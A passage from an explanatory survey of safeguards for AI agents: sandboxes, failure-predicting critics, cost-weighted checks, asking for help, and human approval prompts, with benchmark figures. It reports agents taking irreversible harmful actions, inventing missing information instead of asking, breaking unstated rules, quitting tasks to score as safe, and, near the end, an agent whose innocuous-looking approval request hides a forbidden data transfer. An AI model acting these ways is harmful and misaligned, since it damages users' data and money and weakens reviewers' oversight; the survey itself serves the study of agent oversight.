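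Making the predictions optional did not solve the problem. The agents consulted the world model in 25% to 47% of runs on computer tasks, and safety improved for two models and declined for the other two. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) had already studied agents that could simulate irreversible choices, such as whether to break down a door or crawl through an air vent. According to Zhao and colleagues, that study found that agents may rarely use the simulation or may misread its results, and that requiring them to use it did not help consistently.

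### Trying the action on a copy

Software can run the proposed action in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system, and observe the result instead of predicting it. Some commands also have a dry-run option, which lists the changes they would make without making them. For example, `git clean -n` lists the files that `git clean` would delete from a project.

A trial of this kind can reveal effects that are missing from a tool's name and description. In one task from *SABER* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, two tools both seem plausible, but one moves a limited set of files and the other deletes a cache that other work shares. Only the recorded changes to the file system show this difference.

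Zhao and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-27B did no better with results from a sandbox than with predictions. Its safety score was 84.7 with sandbox results and 85.1 with predictions, and its completion score was 78.3 with sandbox results and 82.4 with predictions. The sandbox correctly showed the immediate effect of each action, but the agent still broke rules later in the run. For instance, copying a confidential file to a working folder may be harmless until a later step shares the folder.

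A sandbox also predicts an action's effects only as well as it copies the real system. A project folder is easy to copy, but an agent may also use e-mail, calendars and other services run by outside companies, which are harder to copy. In *CLAWSBENCH*, Li, Choe and colleagues (2026) built simulated versions of Gmail, Slack and three other services for testing agents. They compared the simulations with recorded responses from real accounts, found 11 recurring types of bug in their simulations and documented 65 peculiarities of the real services. A guard that relied on such a copy would need updating whenever the real services changed. A simulated e-mail account can show that a message would be sent, but not what the recipients would do after reading it.

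### When the guard lacks the same fact as the agent

Suppose a user asks an agent to clear the old orders from a test database. A configuration file contains the wrong address, so the agent has connected to the production database, which holds real customers' orders. The agent writes a correct deletion command.

| Check | Information it uses | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules for commands | The command and the installed programs | Passes, because the command is valid |
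| Second model | The request, the record of the run and the command | Passes, if the record describes the database as a test copy |
| World model | Usually the same record | Predicts the loss of test data |
| Trial in a sandbox | The command's effect on a copy of the database | Shows how many orders would disappear, but not that they are real |
| Query to the live database | The address and contents of the connected database | Can show that this is the production database |

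A more capable second model might detect a clue to the database's identity, such as an unfamiliar address in an earlier result. If the record contains no clue, the model can at best flag the uncertainty and request a check. A different model from the agent's helps with reasoning errors but doesn't supply the missing fact.

Tests of single actions can easily miss this problem. In *OSGuard*, the people who labelled the actions had the same information as the guards. If an action was dangerous because of something that neither the screen nor the request showed, the labellers would have had no reason to mark it unsafe, and a guard that allowed it would have counted as correct. The tests of whole tasks avoid this because software inspects the final state of the computer.

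Althoubi tested fixed rules only on commands and edits, but suggests extending them to facts about the live system, such as whether a file path exists or whether a planned database change satisfies a constraint. In the database example, a rule could allow bulk deletions only at addresses on a list of test databases. The rule would block the command without judging the agent's intentions, if someone had foreseen the danger and kept the list correct.

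## Trials in which a predicted failure triggers an automatic correction

Predicting a failure is useful only if something can be done about it. In a fully automatic system, software responds by undoing the agent's last action, adding advice to the agent's context or handing the task to a stronger model. These corrections can rescue failing runs, but they can also cause failures in runs that would have succeeded. In several trials, the corrections caused more failures than they prevented.

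### Undoing an action or adding a warning

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a critic, a language model with 0.6 billion parameters, to estimate at each step whether an agent's run will fail. Their paper, *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (earlier titled *The Intervention Paradox*), compares two responses to a predicted failure. In one, software undoes the agent's last action and lets the agent try again. In the other, the action stands, but the agent receives a warning that it may be about to fail. The critic could intervene up to three times in a run of at most 15 actions.

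The researchers tested four versions, pairing both responses with the critic's raw scores and with recalibrated ones. The table gives success rates for three agents on HotpotQA, ALFWorld (a simulated household) and GAIA (assistant tasks that require web browsing and other tools).

| Benchmark and agent | No intervention | Best version | Worst version |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 54.7% | 49.7% |
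| HotpotQA, GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 70.3% | 66.7% |
| HotpotQA, MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.5% | 34.7% |
| GAIA, Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 14.5% | 8.9% |
| GAIA, GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 31.1% | 23.3% |
| GAIA, MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 16.7% | 12.2% |
| ALFWorld, Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 8.6% | 6.9% |
| ALFWorld, GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 15.8% | 13.4% |
| ALFWorld, MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 16.6% | 15.3% |

For MiniMax on GAIA, even the best version lost 30 percentage points. The largest gain was 2.8 points, for Qwen on ALFWorld. The large losses are clear, but the gain is uncertain because the ALFWorld experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 4 points or more.

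The critic's AUROC was 0.94 on new tasks, but this figure pools steps from only 21 tasks and may mostly reflect which tasks were hard. On HotpotQA, the critic was little better than chance at choosing when to intervene. In a separate comparison with Qwen, the success rate was 51% when the critic triggered interventions and 49% when interventions happened equally often at random steps. A critic with 14 billion parameters did not predict failure any better.

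### The recovery and disruption condition

Whether a correction helps on average depends on three rates. Let p be the share of tasks that the agent fails without intervention. The recovery rate r is the share of those failures that become successes with intervention, and the disruption rate d is the share of the original successes that become failures. Intervention then adds p × r to the success rate and removes (1 − p) × d from it:

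change in success = p × r − (1 − p) × d

The change is positive when p × r > d − p × d. Moving the terms with p to one side gives p × (r + d) > d, so intervention helps only if

p > d / (r + d)

If corrections disrupt successes at the same rate as they rescue failures, they help only when the agent would otherwise fail more than half its tasks. Both this condition and the execution threshold for a single call compare a benefit with a loss, but here p describes a whole set of tasks.

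Vasudev and colleagues recommend estimating these rates in a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks, run with and without the intervention, and deploying the intervention only if p is safely above the threshold. In their 50-task ALFWorld pilot with Qwen, p was about 0.89, r about 0.12 and d about 0.56. The threshold is 0.56 / (0.12 + 0.56), or about 0.82, so the intervention should help. The expected gain is 0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56, or about 4.5 percentage points.

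The formula always reproduces the change in the pilot that supplied its inputs, so this result does not test whether the estimates hold for other tasks. Qwen failed 94% of the full set of 202 tasks, and with the pilot's r and d the formula would give a gain of about 8 points. Undoing actions raised Qwen's success rate in that set by only 1.1 to 2.1 points.

The effect estimated from a small pilot can also be in the wrong direction. If r in the example were 0.07 instead of 0.12, the gain would vanish, and that is a difference of only about two recovered tasks among the 45 or so failures in 50 tasks. The estimate of d is based on even fewer cases, because the agent succeeded on only about five tasks in each pass through the pilot. A developer whose agent is close to the threshold would need a much larger pilot.

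### How corrections spoil good runs

On HotpotQA and GAIA, Vasudev and colleagues traced the disrupted runs to interventions in the first two steps, when the agent was already about to succeed. When asked which star of the television series *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*, Qwen immediately had the right answer, Laurie Metcalf, but the critic intervened and the agent began searching instead. The search set off another alarm, and the agent ran out of steps without answering. MiniMax often failed the same way, and the share of its HotpotQA runs that ended without an answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%.

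Allowing interventions only after the fifth step raised Qwen's success rate on HotpotQA to 53%, still below the 57% it achieved without interventions. On ALFWorld, the same rule removed the gain from intervening. More detailed warnings did not reliably help either. Replacing a generic warning with the agent's own model's explanation of what might be wrong raised Qwen's success rate on HotpotQA from 49.7% to 54.0%, but lowered MiniMax's from 36.7% to 24.7%.

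A correction can also be unnecessary when the critic correctly identifies an error. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,403 errors in recorded runs of agents using websites and desktop programs. The agents fixed 725 of them (52%) without outside help, often within a few steps. In one run, an agent looking for a flight typed the departure airport into the browser's address bar, noticed the mistake one step later and returned to the airline's site.

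Across the four models, agents fixed 33% to 66% of their errors. Duan and colleagues trained a classifier to predict which errors an agent would fix. It did somewhat better than existing methods, but they did not test whether using it to time interventions improves results. Their findings apply mainly to errors that the agent can still undo.

Better predictions alone would not make these corrections very effective. Vasudev and colleagues calculated that if the critic intervened only in runs that would otherwise fail, success on HotpotQA would rise by 7.7 points for Qwen, 4.7 for GLM and 4.0 for MiniMax. Running each task twice and always choosing the better result would add 11.0, 6.7 and 11.0 points respectively. That alternative also assumes a perfect judge, and it suits questions better than actions, since an agent can't undo some actions, such as sending an e-mail.

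This ceiling applies to undoing an action and retrying with the same agent. A more useful correction could rescue more failing runs, and better timing could reduce how often a correction spoils a run that would have succeeded.

### Training on the effects of intervening

A monitor can learn to predict how much an intervention would help, rather than how likely the agent is to fail. Zhang and colleagues, who had shown that equally risky runs can need different responses, compared the two approaches by changing only what their monitor learned to predict. They measured regret, the gap in utility between the best available choice and the system's choice. In ALFWorld, average regret was 0.51 when the monitor learned to predict failure and 0.09 when it learned to predict the utility of handing over to an expert.

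Those figures come from replayed runs with an ideal expert. In a live trial on 300 new ALFWorld tasks, the system could hand tasks to GPT-5.4 instead. With a controller trained on the results of past interventions, the system handed over 35% of the tasks, and the agent and GPT-5.4 together completed 45% of all 300. With a controller triggered by predicted failure, it handed over 48%, and the overall completion rate was 37%. When it handed over every task, the completion rate was 40%.

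The trial penalised a failed task as heavily as it rewarded a success. On that scale, the better controller scored only 0.03 more than it would have by quitting every task immediately. Learning from interventions brought little benefit in replays of mathematics and HotpotQA questions, where the intervention was to have the same model check its answer.

Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *From Uncertainty to Action*, measured the effects of corrections in much more detail. They recorded 1,864 runs by two agents, built on Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-35B, in ALFWorld, the simulated shop WebShop and the simulated apps of AppWorld. They then returned to every step except the last, inserted a message into the agent's context and let the agent finish. They tried four kinds of message:

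- The agent's own model reflects on its progress towards the goal.
- A critic checks the work in a copy of the environment and suggests a corrected action.
- A stronger model chooses the next action.
- An adviser compares the run with a list of the agent's past failure patterns and recommends what to do next.

The resulting table held about 82,000 alternative endings. On AppWorld, correcting a successful run at a random step lowered its score on average, with every message the researchers used. The average loss reached 0.14 for Gemma and 0.32 for Qwen, on a scale from 0 to 1.

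The table also showed that corrections often work best at a different step from the error. In AppWorld runs that a correction could rescue, the first step that a judge marked as wrong usually came in the last third of the run, while corrections helped most in the middle. The uncertainty scores that best identified failing runs were also poor guides to where to correct them. P(True), the probability a model assigns to its own work being correct, was among the weakest at detecting failure but the most consistent at finding useful places to intervene. Even so, its ranking of the steps typically had a correlation of only 0.15 with the measured benefit.

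### When to add guidance

Li and colleagues used the table to build a monitor called VoS, short for "value of steering". Here, steering means adding text to the agent's context, not changing its hidden states. While an agent is working, VoS operates as follows:

1. After each step, software computes 14 uncertainty scores from the model's token probabilities, including P(True).
2. A regression model trained on the table predicts how much guidance at this point would change the final score.
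3. If the predicted gain is above a threshold, the adviser writes a diagnosis and suggests up to three actions.
4. The software adds this advice and the list of past failure patterns to the agent's context, and the agent continues.

A second version waits until the run is complete, then returns to the step with the highest predicted gain and continues from there.

The researchers set VoS's threshold so that guidance would reach only a chosen share of the successful runs in the training data, between 5% and 30%, which limits the disruption rate d in the earlier formula. Suppose an agent fails 30% of its tasks, the monitor interrupts 10% of the runs that would succeed, and half of those then fail. Then d is 0.05, and the loss is 0.7 × 0.05, or 3.5 percentage points. The correction has to rescue about 12% of the failing runs to break even. If the monitor interrupted every successful run and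 half of them then failed, the loss would be 35 points, more than the 30 points that rescuing every failing run could recover.

The table below gives the share of tasks completed, except for WebShop, where the score measures how well the purchase matches the request.

| Benchmark and agent | No intervention | Guidance during the run | Return after the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, Gemma | 69.0 | 73.6 | 73.4 |
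| AppWorld, Qwen | 65.5 | 66.6 | 66.5 |
| ALFWorld, Gemma | 74.5 | 82.6 | 85.2 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen | 52.5 | 71.1 | 78.4 |
| WebShop, Gemma | 66.7 | 72.6 | 72.3 |
| WebShop, Qwen | 62.5 | 65.6 | 67.1 |

VoS improved all twelve results, by an average of 7.8 points. The two large gains for Qwen on ALFWorld account for almost half of the total gain, and the other ten average 4.9 points. By contrast, giving guidance in every AppWorld run lowered Qwen's score by 9.9 points.

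Part of the improvement comes from luck, because an agent that repeats the end of a run may succeed the second time without any advice. Li and colleagues therefore repeated the runs from the same steps without advice and subtracted the resulting change. When VoS returned to a completed ALFWorld run, 17.3 points of Qwen's 25.9-point improvement and 5.0 of Gemma's 10.7 remained after the subtraction. For Qwen on AppWorld, advice during the run helped no more than repeating the run without it.

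The monitor's training target affected scores here too. When the researchers trained it to predict failure instead of the effect of guidance, Gemma scored 69.3 on AppWorld with the version that returns after the run, barely above the 69.0 without intervention. The version that acts during the run scored 72.5, still below the original monitor's 73.6.

Guidance makes a run longer. On AppWorld, each piece of advice required about 3,600 tokens for Gemma and 6,600 for Qwen, but this was 5% to 7% of the tokens an intervention used. Most of the tokens came from the extra steps the agent took afterwards. Computing P(True) also roughly doubles the text the model has to process at each step, unless the software can reuse the stored context.

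Building the table takes the most computation. Each combination of agent and benchmark required about 14,000 continuations, and a developer would need a new table for a different agent or kind of task. Zhang and colleagues kept 92% of their controller's gain with a quarter of the extra continuations by choosing the most uncertain cases. Both methods need an environment that software can reset thousands of times, so the data can come from a simulated shop but not from real purchases. VoS also requires access to token probabilities.

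### Matching the check to the possible harm

VoS aims to complete more tasks, so it treats a failed search and a failed payment alike if both end the task. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *CASEL*, propose a system that also considers how much damage a wrong call would do. Before each call, CASEL estimates five things:

- the probability that the call is wrong
- the harm it would do if it were wrong, from 0 to 1
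- whether anyone can reverse it or compensate for it
- whether the request is ambiguous
- whether the agent is relying on outdated information

If the request is too ambiguous, CASEL asks the user. If the information is too old, the agent reads it again. Otherwise, CASEL chooses between running the call directly, having another check verify it, trying it in a sandbox and asking a person to approve it. Each option has a cost:

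cost = γ × probability of error × harm + computing cost + cost of a person's time

γ is the share of errors that remain after the check. The researchers assumed γ is 1 with no check, 0.42 after verification, 0.15 after a sandbox trial and 0.04 after approval. The sandbox is available only for reversible changes, and approval only for irreversible actions that could do serious harm.

Suppose three calls each have a 20% chance of being wrong. The harm from an error is 0.05 for a search, 0.4 for a file edit and 0.9 for a bank transfer. With the paper's basic cost settings, the options compare as follows:

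| Call | Run directly | Verify | Try in a sandbox | Ask for approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 0.01 | 0.02 | – | – |
| File edit | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.04 | – |
| Bank transfer | 0.18 | 0.10 | – | 0.06 |

CASEL would run the search, try the edit in a sandbox and ask a person about the transfer.

The evidence for CASEL comes entirely from a simulation in which no language model acted. The researchers generated runs of 20 actions each, and 14% of the actions were irreversible. They counted a run as harmful if it contained at least one failed action with serious consequences. The last four methods in the table had access to the same checks and used the same amount of computation.

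| Method | Harmful runs | Runs with no failed action | Actions sent for approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 32.8% | 29.5% | 0% |
| Check the calls most likely to be wrong | 14.8% | 48.8% | 6.9% |
| Check the calls that could do most harm | 4.4% | 43.5% | 13.8% |
| Check the calls with the highest probability × harm | 5.8% | 46.3% | 12.6% |
| CASEL | 7.0% | 47.0% | 8.7% |

Taking harm into account cut the share of harmful runs by half or more. Simply multiplying the probability of error by the harm led to fewer harmful runs than CASEL did, but CASEL needed fewer approvals, about 1.7 per run instead of 2.5. All three methods that considered harm let slightly more minor errors through than the one that considered only probability.

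The researchers set the effectiveness of each check themselves, so the absolute figures are weak evidence about real agents. When they halved the effectiveness of every check, 21% of CASEL's runs were harmful. They never tested the response to outdated information. CASEL is also only partly automatic, since its strongest check is a person, who the researchers assumed would catch almost every error.

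The researchers also tried setting a fixed limit on the total risk in each run and requiring stronger checks once the agent reached it. With the same amount of computation, this raised the share of harmful runs from 7.0% to 11.8%, because the system used checks on low-risk actions late in the run.

### Correcting a run and preventing an irreversible action

Vasudev et al. and Li et al. tested interventions that take effect after the triggering action has run. Undoing the action works in a simulated household or a question-answering task, but not if the action was a payment. Advice that arrives after a deletion can only influence what the agent does next. To prevent irreversible harm, software has to stop the tool call before it runs.

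Some systems delay when an action becomes irreversible. In *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026), an agent edits a temporary copy of its files, and outgoing messages stay in a queue. When the agent finishes, software checks the whole task, then either applies the changes and sends the messages or discards everything. Discarding the changes typically took about 4 milliseconds in the researchers' tests. Holding messages doesn't suit tasks in which the agent needs a reply to continue.

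Preventing irreversible harm can justify an intervention that lowers the success rate. Suppose the agent would take a harmful irreversible action in a share h of runs, the intervention prevents a share b of these actions, and each would do L times as much damage as a successful task is worth. If the intervention itself costs little, it is worthwhile when

h × b × L > (1 − p) × d − p × r

The right side is the net loss in the success rate. For example, suppose harmful actions occur in 1 run in 1,000, and an intervention prevents 80% of them but lowers the success rate by 5 percentage points. Over 1,000 runs, it prevents an average of 0.8 harmful actions and loses a net 50 successful tasks, so it is worthwhile if the damage from a harmful action is more than 62.5 times the value of a successful task. Losing a customer database could easily do that much damage, but a badly formatted file would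 not.

Intervening only before risky actions reduces the loss. HotpotQA agents search for information and answer questions, so a guard that acted only on irreversible calls would not have intervened in their runs. Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) took a similar approach with *SABER*, a safeguard unrelated to the coding benchmark of the same name. It intervenes only before actions that change something, such as cancelling a booking. These actions made up 14% to 18% of the steps in simulated airline and shop tasks.

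One part of the safeguard works without a person. Before such an action, a second model sends the agent a reminder of the relevant rules, such as the rule that customers can't change basic economy tickets. The type of action triggers the reminder, so the safeguard doesn't have to predict failure. With this reminder and a shortened conversation history, the success rate of Qwen3-Thinking-235B rose from 58.0% to 68.0% on the airline tasks and from 66.9% to 80.8% on the shop tasks. The trial measured completed tasks, so it doesn't show how much lasting damage the reminders prevented.

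## Experiments on stopping to ask a person

Automatic corrections can use only information available to the agent and its software. A person may know more, such as which of two bank accounts the user meant, and can stop an action that no written rule forbids. How much asking helps depends on whether the agent asks in time and whether the person's decision is better than the agent's guess.

### Asking when several actions remain plausible

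KnowNo, an early system of this kind, chose a robot's next step and asked for help when unsure. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, give the example of a person who tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave when the counter holds a plastic bowl and a metal one. The metal bowl could damage the microwave, so the robot should ask. KnowNo works in four steps:

1. A language model writes four candidate next steps, labelled A to D. Software adds option E, a step not on the list.
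2. The model answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right, and software reads the probability of each letter.
3. Software keeps every option whose probability reaches a threshold.
4. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns scores into a set of options that contains the right one at a chosen rate. Suppose a developer wants a rate of 80% and has nine past scenarios in which the right step is known. From highest to lowest, the model gave the right steps these probabilities:

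0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.45, 0.30, 0.10

If a new scenario comes from the same source, the probability of its right step is equally likely to take any of ten places in this order. It takes one of the first eight places 80% of the time, so the threshold is the eighth value, 0.30. In general, with N past scenarios and an accepted error rate ε, the threshold is the k-th highest value, where

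k = ⌈(N + 1) × (1 − ε)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. If the model now gives the plastic bowl 0.48 and the metal bowl 0.40, both options pass and the robot asks. If one option has 0.75 and no other has more than 0.15, the robot acts.

The model's probabilities don't need to be calibrated, because poor scores lead to more questions. In kitchen tasks with a target of 85%, plans based on GPT-3.5 were right 87% of the time even though the model favored certain answer letters. But it needed help in 86% of scenarios, compared with 67% for Google's PaLM-2L.

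For tasks with several steps, Ren and colleagues calibrated on whole sequences, scoring each by the lowest probability the model gave to any correct step. In a food-sorting experiment, the robot completed 74% of 50 trials against a target of 75%, compared with 38% without help. It asked for help in 92% of the trials.

The guarantee assumes that new scenarios come from the same distribution as the calibration scenarios. This assumption fails when an agent gets a new tool or starts work on an unfamiliar system. If the right steps in the new setting typically have a probability of 0.2, a threshold of 0.30 excludes most of them, and the agent may run a wrong action without asking because no other action is left. The guarantee also holds only on average, so an agent could meet an 80% target while making all its mistakes on deletions. It also assumes that the person always answers correctly.

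### Permission to quit

Changing the prompt can make some agents much more willing to stop. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 144 tasks with simulated tools such as bank accounts, medical records and smart locks. The requests were harmless but left out something important. The study compared an ordinary prompt with one that allowed the agent to quit at any time. A third prompt required the agent to quit if it could not rule out harm or lacked the information to act safely, unless it could first gather that information safely.

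In one task, the user wants to send all their Bitcoin to the address in a note, but the note lists two addresses. With the ordinary prompt, the agent sent the money to the first address. With permission to quit, it recognised the ambiguity but sent the money there anyway. With the stricter instruction, it stopped and asked which address to use.

Permission to quit raised the average safety score by 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 3, and the stricter instruction raised it by 0.40. The table compares the ordinary prompt with the stricter instruction for five of the models.

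| Model | Tasks quit under the instruction | Safety, before and after | Helpfulness, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 72% | 1.01, 2.22 | 1.05, 1.03 |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 0.89, 1.87 | 1.16, 0.85 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19% | 0.85, 1.14 | 1.06, 1.12 |
| GPT-5 | 12% | 1.78, 2.11 | 1.96, 1.91 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2% | 0.27, 0.39 | 0.63, 0.77 |

Average helpfulness fell by only 0.03, but this figure includes several open-weight models that almost never quit. Among the six proprietary models, safety rose by 0.64 and helpfulness fell by about 0.10.

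These scores come from a simulator, ToolEmu, and don't measure real damage. In ToolEmu, a language model writes the tools' replies and then judges the result. Bonagiri and colleagues used Qwen3-32B for both jobs, so if it is wrong about how a bank transfer works, the same mistake can affect both the simulated transfer and the safety score. They also used a version of the simulator designed to make failures more likely.

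An agent that makes no risky calls gets the highest safety score, 3, even if it quits immediately. Every task had a gap in the request, so the experiment could not measure how often agents would quit clear and harmless tasks. The helpfulness score is only a partial check on this. Most models started near 1, which means a small chance of having done what the user wanted, so quitting could not lower their scores much.

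### Telling a vague request from a difficult task

An agent that quits responds to a vague request the same way it responds to a difficult task. The two scores in Matsnev's method, described earlier, are meant to distinguish these cases. The model first rates how unclear the request is. A score of 0 means the request has only one correct interpretation, 0.5 means the user probably has an unstated preference, and 1 means critical details are missing. At 0.5 or above, the agent must ask the user.

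To test this, Matsnev made half the tasks in WebShop and ALFWorld vague, for example by removing the color from a shopping request or the destination from an instruction to move a mug. An agent that asked about a vague task received the full request. The table shows the share of vague tasks that agents asked about and the share of their questions that were about vague tasks.

| Model | Vague requests queried, WebShop | Queried requests that were vague, WebShop | Vague requests queried, ALFWorld | Queried requests that were vague, ALFWorld |
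|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 11% | 27% | 48% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2-exp | 70% | 55% | 93% | 59% |
| GLM-4.7 | 83% | 69% | 61% | 74% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 51% | 50% | 74% | 56% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26% | 25% | 73% | 71% |

An agent that asked in every run would have an F1 score of 0.67. Only three of the ten results clearly beat that score: GLM in WebShop (0.76), and DeepSeek and GPT-OSS in ALFWorld (both 0.72). In WebShop, GPT-5.1 and GPT-OSS asked about complete requests more often than about vague ones.

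Using two scores still worked better than using one, with an average F1 about 0.28 higher than when the model reported only its confidence in each action. But the extra assessment seems to have distracted some models from the task. DeepSeek's success rate on the modified ALFWorld tasks fell from 54% to 23%. Across all models and benchmarks, including those without vague requests, the average success rate fell from 28.6% to 27.0%.

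Matsnev recorded only whether an agent asked a question during the run, not when, so the results don't show whether the questions came at the right moments.

### Answers that come too late

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured the effect of timing directly. They removed information from 84 tasks and supplied it at a fixed point in each run, whether or not the agent would have asked. Their model of the problem puts a limit on the value of an answer at time t:

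value(t) ≤ value(0) × (1 − C(t))

Here C(t) is the share of the agent's actions so far that depended on the missing information. If an agent has taken 30 actions to build a report for calendar quarters and then learns that the user meant fiscal quarters, it can keep little of that work.

The table shows results on MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tasks with real software tools. Each figure is the average chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds.

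| When the agent received the information | Missing goal | Missing input, such as a data source |
|---|---|---|
| From the start | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| After 10% of the run | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| After 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| After 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| After 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| After 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 |

Information about the goal lost most of its value between 10% and 30% of the way through the run. Information about missing inputs lost value less sharply, possibly because agents could find some of those inputs by exploring. The samples were small, with at most 28 combinations of task and model for each kind of information, so the differences late in the run are uncertain.

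In another 300 sessions on simulated office tasks, agents could choose when to ask. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. If timing matters as much in office tasks as it does on MCP-Atlas, most questions about the goal came too late to help much.

An agent may need to explore before it can see what information is missing, so asking every question at the start doesn't solve the problem. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) found in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* that Claude Opus 4.6 asked a person about 61% of the gaps in database tasks when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the task description. An agent can often read first, then ask before it changes anything.

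### Missed and needless questions

HiL-Bench contains 300 coding and database tasks, each with three to five gaps, ambiguities or contradictions that the agent cannot settle alone. For example, a request to count "quick pit stops" gives no cutoff for "quick". The agent can question a simulated person, who answers only if the question concerns one of these problems. The table gives the share of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts.

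| Model and tasks | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Gaps missed | Needless questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex, databases | 86% | 5% | 86% | 45% |
| GPT-5.4, databases | 86% | 17% | 77% | 46% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, databases | 89% | 35% | 41% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, databases | 91% | 39% | 39% | 46% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, coding | 67% | 2% | 77% | 44% |
| GPT-5.4, coding | 67% | 1% | 73% | 48% |
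| Gemini 3.1 Pro, coding | 85% | 5% | 64% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, coding | 69% | 9% | 65% | 74% |

Success rates were low partly because an agent had to resolve every gap in a task to solve it. If an agent has a 60% chance of asking about each of four gaps, independently, it asks about all four in 13% of attempts. With three attempts, it would solve about a third of the tasks, close to what Gemini and Claude achieved on databases. The figures may also overstate how many questions were needless, because a sensible question counted as needless if it didn't match a planned gap.

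Later models showed the same pattern in simulated consumer apps. *AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) contains 516 tasks in which the agent has to clarify a request, report that it is impossible or get approval. Claude Opus 4.7 completed 48.6% of them. GPT-5.5 completed 41.8%, or 78.1% when it received all the answers in advance. In failed runs, agents did not ask about 60% of the necessary questions, and more than half of the questions they did ask were unnecessary. Some agents recognised that information was missing but invented it, and others received a useful answer and then forgot an earlier requirement.

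The newest models still ask many of the wrong questions. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra asked for clarification in 23.0% of cases on information tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, while no other model exceeded 5%. Only 24% of all the models' questions concerned something the user had left out, while 53% concerned something the user had already stated. *iPrefBench* (2026) found that agents operating phones phrased questions well but often failed to recognise when to ask one.

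An agent can complete an ambiguous task by guessing when it should have asked the user, and success rates alone don't distinguish these guesses from good decisions. In *EgoUseBench* (2026), reviewers examined 78 successful runs on ambiguous shopping and web tasks. In 69 of them, the agent had picked the right item while at least one other item still fitted the request.

Training can improve the decision to ask. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a 32-billion-parameter model for asking relevant questions and finding more of the gaps. It improved at both and solved more tasks, and the improvement carried over between coding and database tasks. *CLEAT* (2026), another training method, produced an agent that asked a question in response to 85.6% of vague instructions and correctly decided whether to ask in 84% of cases. That test used single instructions, so the agent didn't have to discover a gap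 in the middle of a task.

### Rules that the user leaves out

Missing rules are especially dangerous because an agent can complete the task without noticing that they are missing. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models with four kinds of agent software on 48 tasks, removing information about the goal, the context or the rules. It scored whether the agent completed the task separately from whether it followed the rules.

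| Missing information | Task completed | All rules followed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context, such as the data source | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Rules | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

Without the rules, agents completed as many tasks as before, but they broke a rule in every completed task. They also rarely asked questions. Huang and colleagues estimated that if every question had restored the missing information, only 3.2% of runs would have fully succeeded, up from 0%. This implies that agents asked in about 4% of these runs.

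Real users may assume that an agent knows not to open confidential files, so blaming it for breaking that unstated rule is only partly unfair. A missing rule doesn't prompt an agent to ask the way a missing goal usually does, because the agent can keep working without it. Developers may therefore need to require approval for certain kinds of action, whether or not the agent is uncertain.

### What reviewers notice

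Approval helps only if the person can judge the action, and the approval prompt may not show enough information to do so. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the content of an approval prompt affects the reviewer's decisions. In one scenario, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into `report.csv`, then asks for permission to send the file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are allowed, so the request looks harmless unless the reviewer knows how the agent made the file.

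Eighty volunteers each judged six safe and six unsafe actions, using one of four kinds of prompt.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact tool arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's rules and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
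| The same facts, organised around a summary of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Reviewers with the short description approved more than half of the unsafe actions. More information clearly helped, but the added benefit of the summary is uncertain. After adjustment, the summary reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The summary did not help with violations that depended on several steps in sequence, where reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe actions whether they had the log or the summary.

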